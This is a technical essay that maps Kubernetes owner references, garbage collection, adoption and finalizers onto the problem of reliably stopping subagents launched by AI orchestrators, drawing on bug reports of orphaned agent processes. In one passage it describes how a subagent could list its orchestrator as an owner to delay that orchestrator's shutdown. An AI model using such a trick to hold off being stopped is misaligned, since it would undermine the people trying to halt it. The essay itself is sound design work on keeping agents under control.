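# Kubernetes owner references and cascading deletion as a model for stopping spawned AI agents

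## AI agents that launch other agents, and the parts of Kubernetes needed here

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result of each action before it chooses the next. Some agents can also launch other agents. The launching agent, called the orchestrator, splits its task into parts and gives each part to a subagent, which does the work and reports back. The agent platform is the software that starts, runs, records and stops all of these agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and Factory's Droid are two such platforms for programming.

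Stopping an orchestrator does not always stop its subagents. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines, handles a similar problem with cascading deletion. One stored record can name another as its owner, and when someone deletes the owner, Kubernetes by default also deletes the records that depend on it, and then the records that depend on those. Agent platforms could copy this approach, and the Kubernetes version is precise enough to show what that would involve.

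### How a launched agent runs

Missions, Factory's product for long projects, is a typical arrangement. According to Factory, an orchestrator divides a project into milestones and each milestone into features. Each feature gets a fresh worker session, so no single session has to keep the whole project in context. At the end of a milestone, workers run tests and review the accumulated work. If they find faults, the orchestrator creates more work, so nobody can list all of a mission's subagents in advance.

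The simplest subagent is a local process, a single program running on the user's own machine. The operating system gives the process a number and records which process started it. A user who knows the number can kill the process.

A subagent may also have its own session, which is the stored conversation and settings that a process loads and continues. Killing the process usually leaves the session in storage, and someone can resume it later. In Claude Code, users can dispatch and watch sessions from a screen called agent view, and Anthropic notes that a dispatched session keeps running after the user closes the view.

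A subagent can also be a remote job on another machine. Factory's *Droid Computers* (2026) introduced persistent machines, either in Factory's cloud or supplied by the user. An agent on one of the cloud machines keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, and killing processes on the laptop doesn't affect it.

These forms overlap, since a remote job also has a session and a process that runs it. In the last two forms, users want the agent to keep running after the window closes, and vendors advertise that it does. So a platform cannot end everything when the window closes.

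### Two reports of agents left running

Issue 859 in Factory's public tracker, *Mission/subagent worker processes become orphaned at 100% CPU when TUI session dies*, is a clear example of spawned agents that keep running when nobody wants them to. Its author, harshav167, reports that workers run indefinitely after a Droid terminal session ends abruptly through a crash, a force-quit or a closed window. To reproduce the fault, a user starts a session, launches a Mission or some subagents, and force-quits the terminal. A count afterwards came to 63 leftover worker processes.

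The report lists each of them at 100% CPU and warns that they can crash the machine. Few desktop machines have 63 processor cores, so all 63 workers could hardly have used a full core at once, but workers that take all the available processor time are still a problem. Their output may also crash the terminal by using up memory. If so, the sessions with the most subagents are the most likely to lose track of them.

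A daemon, a background program with no window of its own, had started the workers on the terminal session's behalf. The daemon apparently kept running after the crash, so the workers still had a running parent in the operating system's process table. The session they were working for was gone, but the process table does not record which session a process is working for.

Whether Factory has fixed the fault is unclear. Factory's *Full Changelog* (2026) has no entry between 10 March and 1 September that names orphaned workers, though several come close:

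- On 23 April, Factory made the command-line program clean up background processes when it exits.
- On 2 July, it listed as a bug fix that background processes started by an agent now keep running after `droid exec` exits. This is the command that the 63 workers were running.
- On 21 July, it fixed Missions so that they pause correctly when someone interrupts the orchestrator.

The April change may have helped, but a program that crashes cannot always clean up after itself. The April and July changes also have opposite effects, and both could be right. If an agent starts a web server so that the user can try out a new page, the server should probably keep running after the agent stops, but a worker should not keep running after its mission has ended. To treat the two differently, the platform needs a record of what each process is for.

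The other case is issue 19045 in Claude Code's tracker, summarised in SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, an entry in a collection of fixes for agent errors. Subagent processes stay alive after the parent session ends, accumulate and take up a significant amount of memory. This happens after a crash, a timeout, a keyboard interruption or even a normal exit. The cause given in the entry is a fault in OpenClaw, a different product, so the entry is useful only for its description of the symptom.

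The summary has no figures. For a rough idea of scale, theQuert, who wrote *cc-reaper* to clean up leftover Claude Code processes, reports 200 to 400 MB of memory for a typical leftover process and more than 7 GB for a day with several sessions. Those figures relate to a different issue, 20369, and theQuert has some reason to pick severe examples when presenting a clean-up tool.

SynapseAI's remedy is a command that kills every process whose command line contains "claude" followed later by "--resume". This removes the orphans, but it would also kill the subagents of any other session still running on the same machine, because the command matches processes by their command lines and can't determine what launched them.

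Anthropic has fixed a related problem. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.19*, a copy of release notes from January 2026, lists a repair for "dangling" Claude Code processes that remained after the user closed the terminal. The program now catches an error that occurs as it exits and falls back on a forced kill. The note mentions neither subagents nor issue 19045, and a closed terminal is not among the endings in SynapseAI's summary. *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* reports that, in that later version, each subagent call still started a new instance that failed to end. The bug may have been in Cursor, another company's code editor, whose staff suspected their own terminal. By November 2026, Claude Code also had an exit prompt saying that background work is running, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The prompt helps when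 a user exits normally, but not after a crash. None of these changes is a confirmed fix for issue 19045.

These reports all come from individual users and don't show how often the fault occurs, but it affects more than two products. Cursor's staff confirmed a related bug in reply to *Private Workers accumulate without cleanup, leaking MCP server processes*. A worker daemon could hang after receiving the order to shut down, and its child processes (helper programs that supply tools to the agent) kept running too.

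Another Cursor report shows why the operating system's records are not enough. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes*, a user found four test runs still using about 100% CPU each, 19 to more than 25 hours after Cursor's agent had started them. These were ordinary commands, not subagents, but the mechanism is the same. Their original parent had died, and Linux gives an orphaned process a new parent, in this case one named init. The process table therefore no longer showed where the tests had come from, which is what someone cleaning up after the parent's death would need to know. The user traced them by recognising the commands' text from an earlier session.

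### The Kubernetes parts

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. The programs run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Users normally submit an object rather than start containers themselves. An object is a stored record that describes something the cluster should run or keep, such as three copies of a web server. The object is separate from the running servers, which may not match its description at any given moment.

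Every request to create, read, change or delete an object goes to the API server. It checks each request and keeps the objects in a key-value store, a database that finds each entry by its key.

A controller is a program that watches certain objects through the API server and acts when the cluster differs from what they describe. If an object specifies three copies and only two exist, a controller creates a third. Controllers often act by creating more objects, so one user request can produce several records.

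Three kinds of object make up the standard family:

- A Pod describes one or more containers that run together on one machine.
- A ReplicaSet keeps a chosen number of identical Pods in existence.
- A Deployment manages ReplicaSets, and it is usually what the user submits. When the user changes the program's version, the Deployment's controller creates a new ReplicaSet and shrinks the old one.

On each machine, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the containers of the Pods assigned there. Most kinds of objects belong to a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster, so two teams can each have a Deployment named "web" in their own namespaces. An object in one namespace cannot have an owner in another, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*.

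Suppose a user submits a Deployment named "web" that asks for three copies. The Deployment's controller creates a ReplicaSet and marks "web" as its owner. The ReplicaSet's controller creates three Pods and marks the ReplicaSet as theirs. The kubelets start the containers. There are now five records, and each one below the top names the one directly above it:

```
Deployment "web"
└── ReplicaSet
    ├── Pod 1
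    ├── Pod 2
    └── Pod 3
```

If the user deletes "web" and leaves the default settings alone, the Deployment's record goes at once. A controller named the garbage collector then finds a ReplicaSet whose owner no longer exists and deletes it, and after that it finds three Pods in the same position. The kubelets stop the containers. The user named one object and never had to know how many Pods there were. The Pods did not need a link to the Deployment either, since their link to the ReplicaSet was enough. (Kubernetes also uses the phrase "garbage collection" for the kubelet's routine removal of unused containers and images, which is a different mechanism.)

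An object's owner reference, which names its owner, is separate from its labels, which are tags that controllers and users can search by. Many objects may carry the same label for unrelated reasons. According to the Kubernetes documentation, owner references help parts of the system avoid interfering with objects they don't control. SynapseAI's kill command is roughly a search by label with no ownership check, so it can stop unrelated agents that share the label.

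Cascading deletion begins when someone deletes the owner's record, so a crash alone does not trigger it. If the program in a Pod crashes, the Pod's record normally remains, and so does anything that names the Pod as its owner. In the Factory report, a terminal had died but nobody had deleted anything. An agent platform that borrowed the Kubernetes scheme would therefore also need a rule for deciding when an orchestrator is dead and its record should be deleted. If that rule acted too quickly, an orchestrator that lost its connection for a minute would lose all its workers. A Factory fix of 22 May 2026 addresses this risk by keeping active missions running while the network reconnects.

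### One orchestrator, and the agents around it

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator, O, to add a new payment method to an online shop. O launches a researcher, R, to read the payment company's documentation, and a coder, C, to write the change. C then launches a tester, T, as a remote job on a cloud machine, and O may not know that T exists.

An agent, S, keeps a searchable index of the shop's code. O sends it questions, and so does P, a second orchestrator fixing an unrelated bug for one of the user's colleagues.

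```
O
├── R   researcher
├── C   coder
│   └── T   tester, on a cloud machine
└── S   indexing agent

P
└── S   the same indexing agent
```

Now the user stops O. R seems easy to stop, since nothing will read its notes any more. C may be halfway through changing a set of files that only work together, so killing it immediately could leave the shop's code broken. If the platform stops only the agents O launched directly, T keeps testing code that nobody is writing any more, on a machine somebody is paying for. If the platform stops everything O was using, it also stops S, which P still needs, and the colleague's work fails for no reason the colleague can see.

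What stopping O should do to R, C, T and S also depends on the user's intention. The whole task may have been a mistake, and everything done for it should end. Or O may have been planning badly while C was doing fine, and the user would like to keep C and put a better orchestrator in charge of it. The user gives the same order in both cases, so the order alone doesn't show which outcome the user wants.

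## How a Kubernetes object records its owner

Every Kubernetes object has a metadata section, which holds its name, its labels and other facts about the record. If the object has an owner, the metadata also contains a list called `ownerReferences`, with one entry for each owner. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* prints the metadata of a Pod that belongs to a ReplicaSet named "frontend". With a few lines left out and the fields in a more convenient order, it looks like this:

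```
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: frontend-gbgfx
  namespace: default
  labels:
    tier: frontend
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: apps/v1
    kind: ReplicaSet
    name: frontend
    uid: e129deca-f864-481b-bb16-b27abfd92292
    controller: true
    blockOwnerDeletion: true
```

### The six fields

Kubernetes' *OwnerReference* defines the six fields of an entry, the last two of which are optional. The right-hand column below gives a possible equivalent in a record for T, the tester that C launched.

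| Field | Meaning | In T's record |
|---|---|---|
| `apiVersion` | The group and version of the Kubernetes interface that the owner's kind belongs to | The version of the platform's record format |
| `kind` | The owner's type | Agent |
| `name` | The owner's name | C |
| `uid` | The owner's UID, an identifier that Kubernetes gives to one object and never reuses | C's UID |
| `controller` | Whether this owner manages the dependent | True, because C directs T's work |
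| `blockOwnerDeletion` | Whether the dependent can hold up the removal of the owner's record | True if C's record should stay until T has ended |

The version in `apiVersion` does not help identify the owner, since users can read the same object through several versions. But a reference that names an old version can cause trouble when the cluster stops serving that version. The Cluster API project manages whole clusters as Kubernetes objects, and its *Owner References* advises developers to keep the field up to date so that garbage collection keeps working. An agent platform that changed its record format would also have to update T's reference to C, or keep the old format readable.

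The validation code documented at pkg.go.dev allows any kind of object to be an owner except an Event, which is a notice that something has happened in the cluster. Events are presumably excluded because Kubernetes keeps them only briefly. By the same reasoning, T's owner should be C, not the message in which C asked for a tester.

`blockOwnerDeletion` matters only in foreground deletion, when the owner's record stays until its blocking dependents are gone. The first draft of Kubernetes' design for foreground deletion lacked this field, which left a security hole. Anyone with permission to update one object could name any other object as its owner and delay the owner's deletion. With a separate field, the API server can check whether the person setting it has permission to delete the owner. An agent platform needs the same check, because otherwise T could name O as an owner in its own record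 and delay O's shutdown.

### Why the link is on the dependent

Each Pod's record contains a reference to its ReplicaSet, so the controller can write that reference in the same request that creates the Pod. The ReplicaSet's record has no list of its Pods.

The owner already has a UID when the controller creates a Pod, so the request that creates the Pod can include the complete owner reference. If the owner kept a list of its Pods instead, the controller would have to create the Pod first, because a Pod has no UID until the API server stores it, and then add the UID to the list in a second request. A crash between the two requests would leave the Pod missing from the list.

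The owner's record doesn't have to change when it gains a dependent, so several programs can create dependents of the same owner at once without competing to update it. But finding all of an owner's dependents takes more work. According to the original design, as quoted in Alibaba Cloud's *Kubernetes GC in v1.3*, a program can either look them up in a graph that the garbage collector maintains or list every object that might be a dependent and read its references.

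In *ControllerRef proposal*, a design document last edited in February 2017, gmarek and enisoc rejected keeping the links in the controllers' memory because large numbers of objects could be reshuffled among the controllers if the program that runs them crashed. Stored links also let controllers in separate programs see which objects are already taken.

All of this depends on the creator including the reference. Cluster API's guidance is that developers should create every object with an owner, even if a more suitable owner will later replace the first one. They should also restore missing references, since some tools, such as the backup program Velero, may remove them.

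An agent platform would first store a record for T that names C, and then start the job on the cloud machine. If C crashed right afterward, anyone could still trace T to C and from there to O, without O having to keep track of T. Kubernetes gets this order with almost no extra work, because the kubelet starts containers from stored records. An agent platform would have to enforce it, because if C can start T with an ordinary shell command, T may have no record at all.

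### Names and UIDs

An owner reference needs both the owner's name and its UID. Kubernetes stores objects by name, so a program uses the name to find the owner's record. Only one object of a given kind can have a given name in a namespace at a time, but a new object can reuse the name after the old one is deleted. According to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*, every object created over the cluster's whole lifetime has a different UID. The program can therefore check the UID to tell whether the record it found belongs to the original owner.

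Suppose C has finished, T is still running, and the platform has made O the owner of T. T's owner reference contains the name O and the UID 71a4 (real UIDs are much longer). The user deletes O and, before the platform has dealt with T, starts another orchestrator for a different job and also names it O. The new O has the UID c30e.

If T's reference held only a name, the platform would find the new O and leave T running as if it belonged to an unrelated job. T might then go unnoticed until someone stopped the new O, which would stop T too. With the UID, the platform finds a record named O, sees that c30e and 71a4 don't match, and concludes that T's owner is gone. It can then reclaim T. If the user wants the new O to take over T, someone has to write a new reference.

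A missing owner also stays missing, because nobody can predict the UID of a future object and put it in a reference beforehand, according to a Kubernetes tracker entry on the garbage collector. The garbage collector can therefore cache the fact that a UID is gone instead of querying the API server again for every dependent. A platform could likewise look up the old O once and use the result for both R and T.

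A UID identifies only a record, so it can stay the same when the thing the record describes is replaced. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this for Nodes, the objects that represent machines. If someone rebuilds a machine under the same name and leaves its Node in place, Kubernetes treats the new machine as the old one. Agent platforms would face a similar question whenever an agent restarts. If C's process crashes and the platform resumes C's session with the conversation intact, C should probably keep its UID so that T keeps its owner. If the platform starts an empty session instead, the new agent has no information about T, and a new UID seems safer.

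### Labels, the controller flag and authorship

Controllers find objects by their labels using a selector, a stored search condition such as `tier=frontend`. Some objects need both labels and an owner reference. For example, a Service gives a group of Pods a single network address, and its EndpointSlices list the addresses of the individual Pods. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that the control plane, which manages the cluster, uses labels to find a Service's EndpointSlices. Each EndpointSlice also has an owner reference.

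gmarek and enisoc describe problems caused by relying on labels alone. Controllers whose selectors matched the same Pods kept undoing each other's work. If one called for three Pods and the other for five, the first would delete two and the second would create two more, indefinitely. Some controllers also waited for updates that Kubernetes had delivered to the wrong controller, and users' commands hung. Under the proposal's ownership rules, a controller puts its own reference on everything it creates, and it doesn't change other controllers' objects or count them towards its own total.

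A user could still put the label "payments" on R, C and T to see them together on one screen, but stopping them by that label would carry the same risk as SynapseAI's kill command.

The `controller` flag in an owner reference marks the owner that manages the object. An object can have several owners, but the flag can be true for only one of them, and the API server rejects any update that would set it for a second. The flag doesn't affect cascading deletion, because the garbage collector checks all the owner references.

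Owners without the flag are common. In Cluster API, a Cluster object owns its MachineDeployments, which describe groups of machines, but is not their managing controller. One library described on pkg.go.dev lets developers choose either relationship. It has a function that adds a managing owner, which fails if the object already has one, and another that adds an owner without the flag.

Suppose O launched R, and C now relies on R's notes as well. R's record could list both O and C as owners, with the flag on O. Only O could then give R new instructions.

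An object's creator can be different from its owner. Kubernetes already recorded the creator in a "created-by" annotation in the object's metadata. gmarek and enisoc proposed that several tools should check for a managing owner first and use the annotation only if there was none, because the creator may no longer manage the object. For example, C launched T, but once C has finished and O has taken over, deleting C shouldn't affect T.

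So a record of who launched whom is not quite what a platform needs to stop agents. It would still be worth keeping, for instance to find out why T exists and who approved its cost, but in a separate field that nobody changes. The platform should use the owner reference to decide what to stop.

### Adoption

A controller can also take over an object that it did not create, provided the object has no managing controller. This is called adoption. Kubernetes' *controller ref manager* (2016) contains the code for it. For a ReplicaSet and a Pod, it works roughly as follows:

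1. If the Pod has a managing controller with a different UID, the ReplicaSet's controller leaves the Pod alone.
2. If the Pod has none, the controller checks that the Pod's labels match the ReplicaSet's selector and that neither object is on its way to deletion.
3. Before its first adoption, the controller can fetch the ReplicaSet's record again, in case someone has just deleted it.
4. The controller asks the API server to add its reference to the Pod. The request includes the Pod's own UID, so it fails if someone has replaced the Pod with another of the same name.

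If two controllers try to adopt the same Pod, the first to add its reference succeeds. The API server rejects the other's request because a Pod can have only one managing controller. The check for deletion is needed because a user can delete a ReplicaSet and keep its Pods. Without the check, the ReplicaSet being deleted could adopt them again just after Kubernetes released them. If the user later creates a ReplicaSet with the same selector, it will adopt those Pods.

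Adoption by label can go wrong. In an example from Kubernetes, a ReplicaSet already has the three Pods it needs when a user manually creates two more that have a matching label but run a different program. The ReplicaSet adopts both and immediately terminates them because they exceed its target of three. If the user creates the two Pods first, the ReplicaSet adopts them and adds only one of its own. Two of its three Pods then run the wrong program, and the ReplicaSet won't correct them.

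Controllers for less interchangeable Pods are more selective about which Pods they adopt. A StatefulSet manages Pods with fixed identities, such as the members of a database, and according to gmarek and enisoc it adopts a Pod only if the Pod's name fits the StatefulSet's numbering. They also warn that controllers with overlapping selectors can split up Pods that belong together, which may lose application data.

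The user needs adoption when O has been planning badly but C is doing well. The user deletes O but keeps C, and the platform removes C's reference to O. A new orchestrator then adds an owner reference to C's record, naming itself as the owner. If T still has C as its owner, T's record needs no change, because C's UID is the same. C can have only one managing controller, so two new orchestrators can't both take charge of it.

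It would be safer, though, for the user to choose C and for the request to give C's UID. The new orchestrator should not find C by label, because an orchestrator that already had a coder might adopt C and then stop it as surplus, as happened to the two extra Pods. Another coder can't simply replace C, which has a half-finished change and a long conversation history.

### Which owners an object may name

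An owner reference has no namespace field. If the dependent is in a namespace, its owner must be in the same namespace or be cluster-scoped, which means it belongs to no namespace. A cluster-scoped dependent can have only cluster-scoped owners. Kubernetes treats an owner in the wrong namespace as absent and may delete the dependent as a result.

A likely reason for the rule against cross-namespace owner references is that administrators often grant permissions by namespace. If references could cross namespaces, one team's deletion could remove another team's objects. The rule is not needed to tell owners apart, because UIDs are unique across the whole cluster.

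An agent platform could use projects as its namespaces. O, R, C and T would all belong to the payment project, and T could name C as its owner even though T runs on a cloud machine. Giving each machine its own namespace would be a mistake, because T could then not name C as its owner. If O served the whole company and belonged to no project, R and C could still name it as their owner from inside the payment project. O could not name C as its owner, so ending the payment project would not stop an orchestrator that other projects were using.

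## How the garbage collector decides what to delete

The garbage collector works by one rule. If an object has owner references and none of the owners they name still exists, the collector sends the API server a request to delete the object. The Kubernetes guide to version 1.3, the first release with the collector, gives the rule in nearly the same terms. T has only one owner, C, so the collector requests T's deletion once C's record no longer exists.

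The collector leaves an object with no owner references alone. The current Kubernetes documentation is misleading because it describes the collector as deleting objects that "no longer have owner references" and gives the Pods of a deleted ReplicaSet as an example. Those Pods still have owner references, but the owner no longer exists. The version 1.4 code, reprinted with comments in a post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, skips any object whose list of owners is empty. Otherwise the collector would delete every Deployment that a user had submitted directly. O has no owner either, since no other agent launched it, so the collector would never remove it on its own.

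### The graph

The simplest way to apply the rule is to repeatedly go through every object in the cluster and look up its owner. The first design, as Alibaba Cloud quotes it, had a component for this called the Scanner. In nearly all of its lookups, the owner would still exist. The design therefore added a graph of owners and dependents that the collector updates as objects change, so it needs a full scan only when it starts.

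The proposal describes the component that maintains the graph as "for optimization, not for correctness". The collector uses the graph to choose which objects to check, then checks them against the stored records. An out-of-date graph can delay a deletion, but it shouldn't cause a wrong one.

To build the graph, the collector first gets a list of object types from the API server and keeps those that clients can delete, list and watch. Watching a type means receiving a notice whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an object of that type. According to Kubernetes' *package garbagecollector*, the source documentation for version 1.33, the collector repeats this step periodically, so it picks up types added later. *Kube-controller-manager(GarbageController)* (2024), a commentary on the version 1.25 source, lists Events as the only type the collector skips.

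All the notices go to one thread of the program, the graph builder, which keeps a map from each UID to a node. The source file that defines the graph (Kubernetes, 2016) gives each node the object's identity, its owners, its dependents and a few flags, such as whether the object is being deleted. The node omits the rest of the object, so a Pod's node has no information about the Pod's containers.

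The stored records don't list an object's dependents, so the builder compiles that list. When it reads T's reference to C, it adds T to the list in C's node. It can then find everything C owns in one step.

The builder responds to three kinds of notice:

- When someone creates an object, the builder adds a node and enters it in its owner's list of dependents.
- When someone changes an object, the builder compares the old and new owner references. If a new orchestrator has adopted C, C's node goes into that orchestrator's list.
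- When someone deletes an object, the builder removes its node and puts each of its dependents in a queue called `attemptToDelete`.

A second queue, `attemptToOrphan`, holds owners whose dependents the user wants to keep. Worker threads take objects from the two queues and send the requests to the API server. Version 1.4 ran 20 workers for each queue by default, up from 5 in version 1.3. The workers read the graph but never change it, which avoids most of the work of coordinating several writers. According to the proposal, one builder is enough because it never waits for a response from the API server.

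### The check before each deletion

An object in the deletion queue is only a candidate. Suppose a worker takes C from the queue after the user has deleted O. In the version 1.4 code, the check goes like this:

1. The worker fetches C's current record from the API server. If there is no record, or the record has a different UID, the C in the graph no longer exists. The worker then sends the builder a notice to remove the node.
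2. The worker reads the owner references in the record it has just fetched. If there are none, it leaves C alone.
3. It looks for O's UID in a cache of owners known to be absent. If the UID is there, the worker goes straight to step 5.
4. If the UID isn't in the cache, the worker fetches O's record by name. If it finds a record with the right UID, it leaves C alone. If it finds no record, or one with a different UID, O is absent and the worker adds O's UID to the cache.
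5. The worker asks the API server to delete C.

Step 2 protects C if the user has just handed it to a new orchestrator, because the fetched record includes the change even if the graph doesn't yet.

If the API server returns an error at step 1 or step 4, or doesn't respond at all, the worker puts C back in the queue and tries again later rather than treating the failure as absence. An agent platform should make the same distinction, because a failed lookup is no reason to stop C. The lookup goes to the store of records, not to O itself, so O's network connection doesn't affect it.

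The worker can safely cache the UIDs of missing owners because Kubernetes never reuses a UID. It doesn't cache the UIDs of existing owners, since they may be deleted moments later. In version 1.4 the cache had room for 500 UIDs. When the cache is full, it drops the least recently used entry, and the only effect is another query if that owner comes up again.

In an ordinary deletion, the workers rarely need step 4, because when the builder processes the deletion of an object with dependents, it adds the object's UID to the cache before it queues the dependents.

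### Owners that the collector has not seen

Notices about different types of object arrive through separate watches, so their order isn't guaranteed. The builder may learn of a Pod before the ReplicaSet that owns it, even though the ReplicaSet is older. The same could happen with T and C if the platform stored them as different types. The builder would then have a reference to C's UID but no node for C.

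It then creates a placeholder node, which the source code calls "virtual", from the kind, name and UID in T's reference, and adds it to the deletion queue. Queueing the placeholder doesn't by itself delete C, which may be running normally, because the worker fetches C's record first. If C and its own owner both exist, the worker leaves C alone and keeps rechecking the placeholder until a notice about C arrives and the placeholder becomes an ordinary node. If C has no record, the worker sends the builder an artificial deletion notice, and the builder removes the placeholder and queues T, as it would after a real deletion.

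The repeated checks are needed because someone could create an owner and delete it while the collector's watch was reconnecting. The builder would then never receive a notice about that owner, and without further checks the placeholder could stay in the graph permanently.

Placeholders also let the collector recover from a crash. The graph exists only in memory, so the collector loses it when it stops. Suppose the user deletes O while the collector is down. After restarting, the collector gets no notice of that deletion, but it lists all the existing objects. It finds C with a reference to O but has no node for O, so it creates a placeholder and then finds that O has no record. C then goes into the deletion queue. The collector doesn't need a log of the deletions it missed, because C's reference and O's absence are enough to determine that C should be deleted.

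### From O to C to T

The first proposal includes a worked example, reproduced by CSDN, with a Deployment, its ReplicaSet and their Pods. O, C and T form the same kind of chain. The table covers the case where the platform stores each of them as an object, C's record lists O as its owner, T's record lists C as its owner, and the user deletes O with the default settings.

| Event | Records still stored | Deletion queue | Owners in the absent cache |
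|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends the request | O, C, T | empty | none |
| The API server deletes O and replies to the user | C, T | empty | none |
| The builder processes the deletion of O | C, T | C | O |
| A worker checks C, and the API server deletes it | T | empty | O |
| The builder processes the deletion of C | T | T | O, C |
| A worker checks T, and the API server deletes it | none | empty | O, C |
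| The builder processes the deletion of T | none | empty | O, C |

The user receives a reply at the second row, before T's record has changed. According to the Kubernetes version 1.4 guide, a success code for this kind of request means that the owner is deleted, while the dependents are deleted separately. A platform that displayed "stopped" at that moment would be correct about O's record, but T might still be running.

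The collector checks one link at a time and never compares T with O, so the method works for a chain of any length. The disadvantage is that a longer chain takes more rounds, because T can't enter the queue until C's record has gone.

C might also launch a second tester, T2, during the deletion. A program that listed O's descendants once and then killed them would miss T2. The garbage collector finds T2 whether or not C's node is still in the graph. If the node is there when T2's record appears, the builder adds T2 to C's dependents and queues it along with T. If the node is gone, the builder creates a placeholder for C, a worker finds no record for C, and T2 goes into the queue. This only works if T2 has a record that names C. C can also keep launching agents while its process runs.

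An agent platform could save time by following the graph down from O and reclaiming C and T at once. It should still keep the link-by-link check as a second pass, because the first pass could miss T2.

### No deadline

The Kubernetes design for foreground deletion guarantees that dependents will be "deleted eventually". Retries and the rebuilt graph make this guarantee reasonable, but it has no time limit. The wait is normally short in a healthy cluster, but it can be very long when the collector isn't working properly.

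Red Hat's *Timed out waiting for dependency graph builder during GC sync* describes such a case in OpenShift, its Kubernetes-based product. A log from January 2023 shows the collector timing out after waiting 30 seconds for a complete view of the cluster's objects, on attempt 24,845. If every attempt took 30 seconds, the collector had been stuck for more than eight days. Finished Pods stayed in the cluster meanwhile. Red Hat's *Cascading deletion does not work according to the ownerReference dependents* reports the same message in OpenShift 4.6, where deleting a Deployment could leave its ReplicaSet behind.

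The collector counts as synchronised only after it has finished its first reading of every resource type it watches, so one type it can't read may hold up the rest. An older version of the source documentation on pkg.go.dev says that the collector stops all its workers whenever it detects a new type. The version 1.33 documentation omits that line, and the function that starts the collector now takes a time limit for the first synchronisation. Newer versions therefore seem to start with an incomplete graph instead of waiting indefinitely. This is fairly safe because the workers check the stored records before deleting anything, but the collector can still miss dependents of a type it can't read.

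A stuck collector may also go unnoticed. Red Hat's *Warn if there are orphan objects that the garbage collector cannot delete* requests an alert when orphans remain over time, and was still marked unresolved in the stored copy. An agent platform should have this alert from the start, because an agent that runs for eight extra days can go on changing files and spending money, while a leftover Pod mostly wastes memory and processor time. The platform could measure how long the oldest entry has been in the deletion queue and warn someone after a minute or two.

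### Why Kubernetes moved the work to the server

Before the collector took over, the program that requested a deletion often had to carry it out step by step. According to Kubernetes, its command-line tool, kubectl, used to delete a Deployment by finding all the ReplicaSets with matching labels, reducing each to zero Pods, and checking repeatedly until the Pods were gone. It then deleted the ReplicaSets and finally the Deployment. The developers called this routine a reaper.

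If the user's laptop lost its connection halfway through, the Deployment could be left partly dismantled, with nothing in the cluster to finish the job. Any other client had to implement its own version of the routine to get the same result. The reaper also chose its targets by label, which was risky.

The first proposal, from 2016, was to perform cascading deletion on the server and put its logic, previously spread across controllers, in one place. It also let users choose to keep the dependents. In Kubernetes 1.3, the collector was experimental and off by default, and users had to write owner references by hand. Version 1.4 turned it on and had the control plane add the references to a ReplicaSet's Pods. A deletion request that didn't mention dependents still left them in place, whereas today it deletes them by default.

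With the collector, kubectl can send one request and disconnect. The reaper's remaining steps existed only in the memory of a running program, so they were lost if that program stopped. The collector can work out its remaining steps from the stored records, so a replacement on another machine could continue the job. But all cascading deletion in the cluster now depends on the collector, so it all stops when the collector gets stuck, as in Red Hat's cases. This still seems a good trade, because monitoring and repairing one collector is easier than making sure that every client finishes what it started.

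### A cleaner that runs outside the agents

The equivalent for agents is a cleaner that runs as a separate service. When it starts, it reads the stored record of every agent and builds the graph. It then watches for changes, checks each candidate against the records, and reclaims any subagent whose owner is gone. It doesn't need a language model because it only looks up records and compares identifiers. No agent should have permission to pause it.

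Some existing fixes are closer to the old reaper because they rely on the exiting program to do the cleanup, which a crash can prevent. Factory's command-line program cleans up background processes on exit, and Claude Code falls back on a forced kill.

Factory's daemon, which apparently outlived the terminal, was better placed to stop the 63 workers. It could have stopped them all if it had recorded which session each worker belonged to and had a rule for deciding when a session was dead. The records would have to be on disk so that the daemon could find the workers again after crashing itself.

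T runs on a cloud machine, so a daemon on the user's laptop is not enough. The cleaner for remote subagents should run on the platform's servers, close to the records. The user could then stop O, close the laptop and leave the cleaner to deal with C and T.

The Kubernetes collector has a debugging feature that exports its graph so that it can be drawn as a diagram. An agent platform could show a similar diagram to a user who is about to stop O. The diagram would include T even if neither O nor the user knew that C had launched a tester.

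## Foreground, background and orphaning deletion

A user who deletes an object can choose what happens to its dependents by naming one of three policies in the request. Foreground deletion keeps the owner's record in storage until its blocking dependents are gone. Background deletion removes the owner's record immediately, and the garbage collector deletes the dependents afterward. Orphaning deletion removes the owner and keeps the dependents. The deletion of O, C and T above used the background policy, which is the default.

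Under foreground and orphaning deletion, the owner's record has to stay for a while after the deletion request. Kubernetes keeps it in place with finalizers, which it also uses for many other kinds of cleanup.

### Finalizers

A finalizer is a name in a list in an object's metadata. As long as the list has an entry, the API server won't remove the object. The entry contains no code, so some controller has to recognise the name, do the cleanup it stands for and then take it off the list. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes the sequence:

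1. Someone asks the API server to delete the object.
2. The API server writes the time in the object's `deletionTimestamp` field and replies with the code 202, meaning "Accepted". The object is now "terminating", but anyone with access can still read its record.
3. Each responsible controller notices the timestamp, does its cleanup and removes its own entry.
4. Once the list is empty, the API server removes the object.

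The `pv-protection` finalizer, for example, prevents Kubernetes from deleting the record of a storage volume while a Pod is using the volume. If a user tries to delete the volume during that time, it stays in the terminating state until the Pod stops using it.

An agent platform could use a finalizer to undo C's half-finished change. C's record would list a finalizer named, say, `repair-files`, and a controller would restore the last working version of the files before removing the finalizer. The platform would have to add it before anyone stops C, because Kubernetes doesn't allow new finalizers on an object that is already being deleted.

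Nobody can cancel a deletion either. A user can only create a similar object, which has a new UID. If an agent platform followed the same rule, a user who stopped O by mistake couldn't withdraw the order, even while O's record was still visible. A user who only wants time to look at O's work needs a pause instead. Kubernetes lets users suspend and later resume Jobs, which are objects that run Pods until a task is complete.

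### What each policy does

| | Foreground | Background | Orphaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalizer added to the owner | `foregroundDeletion` | none | `orphan` |
| `deletionTimestamp` on the owner | yes | only if the owner already has another finalizer | yes |
| When the owner's record disappears | when no blocking dependent is left | at once | when its dependents no longer refer to it |
| What an observer sees meanwhile | a terminating owner and a shrinking set of dependents | no owner and a shrinking set of dependents | a terminating owner, usually for a moment, and unchanged dependents |

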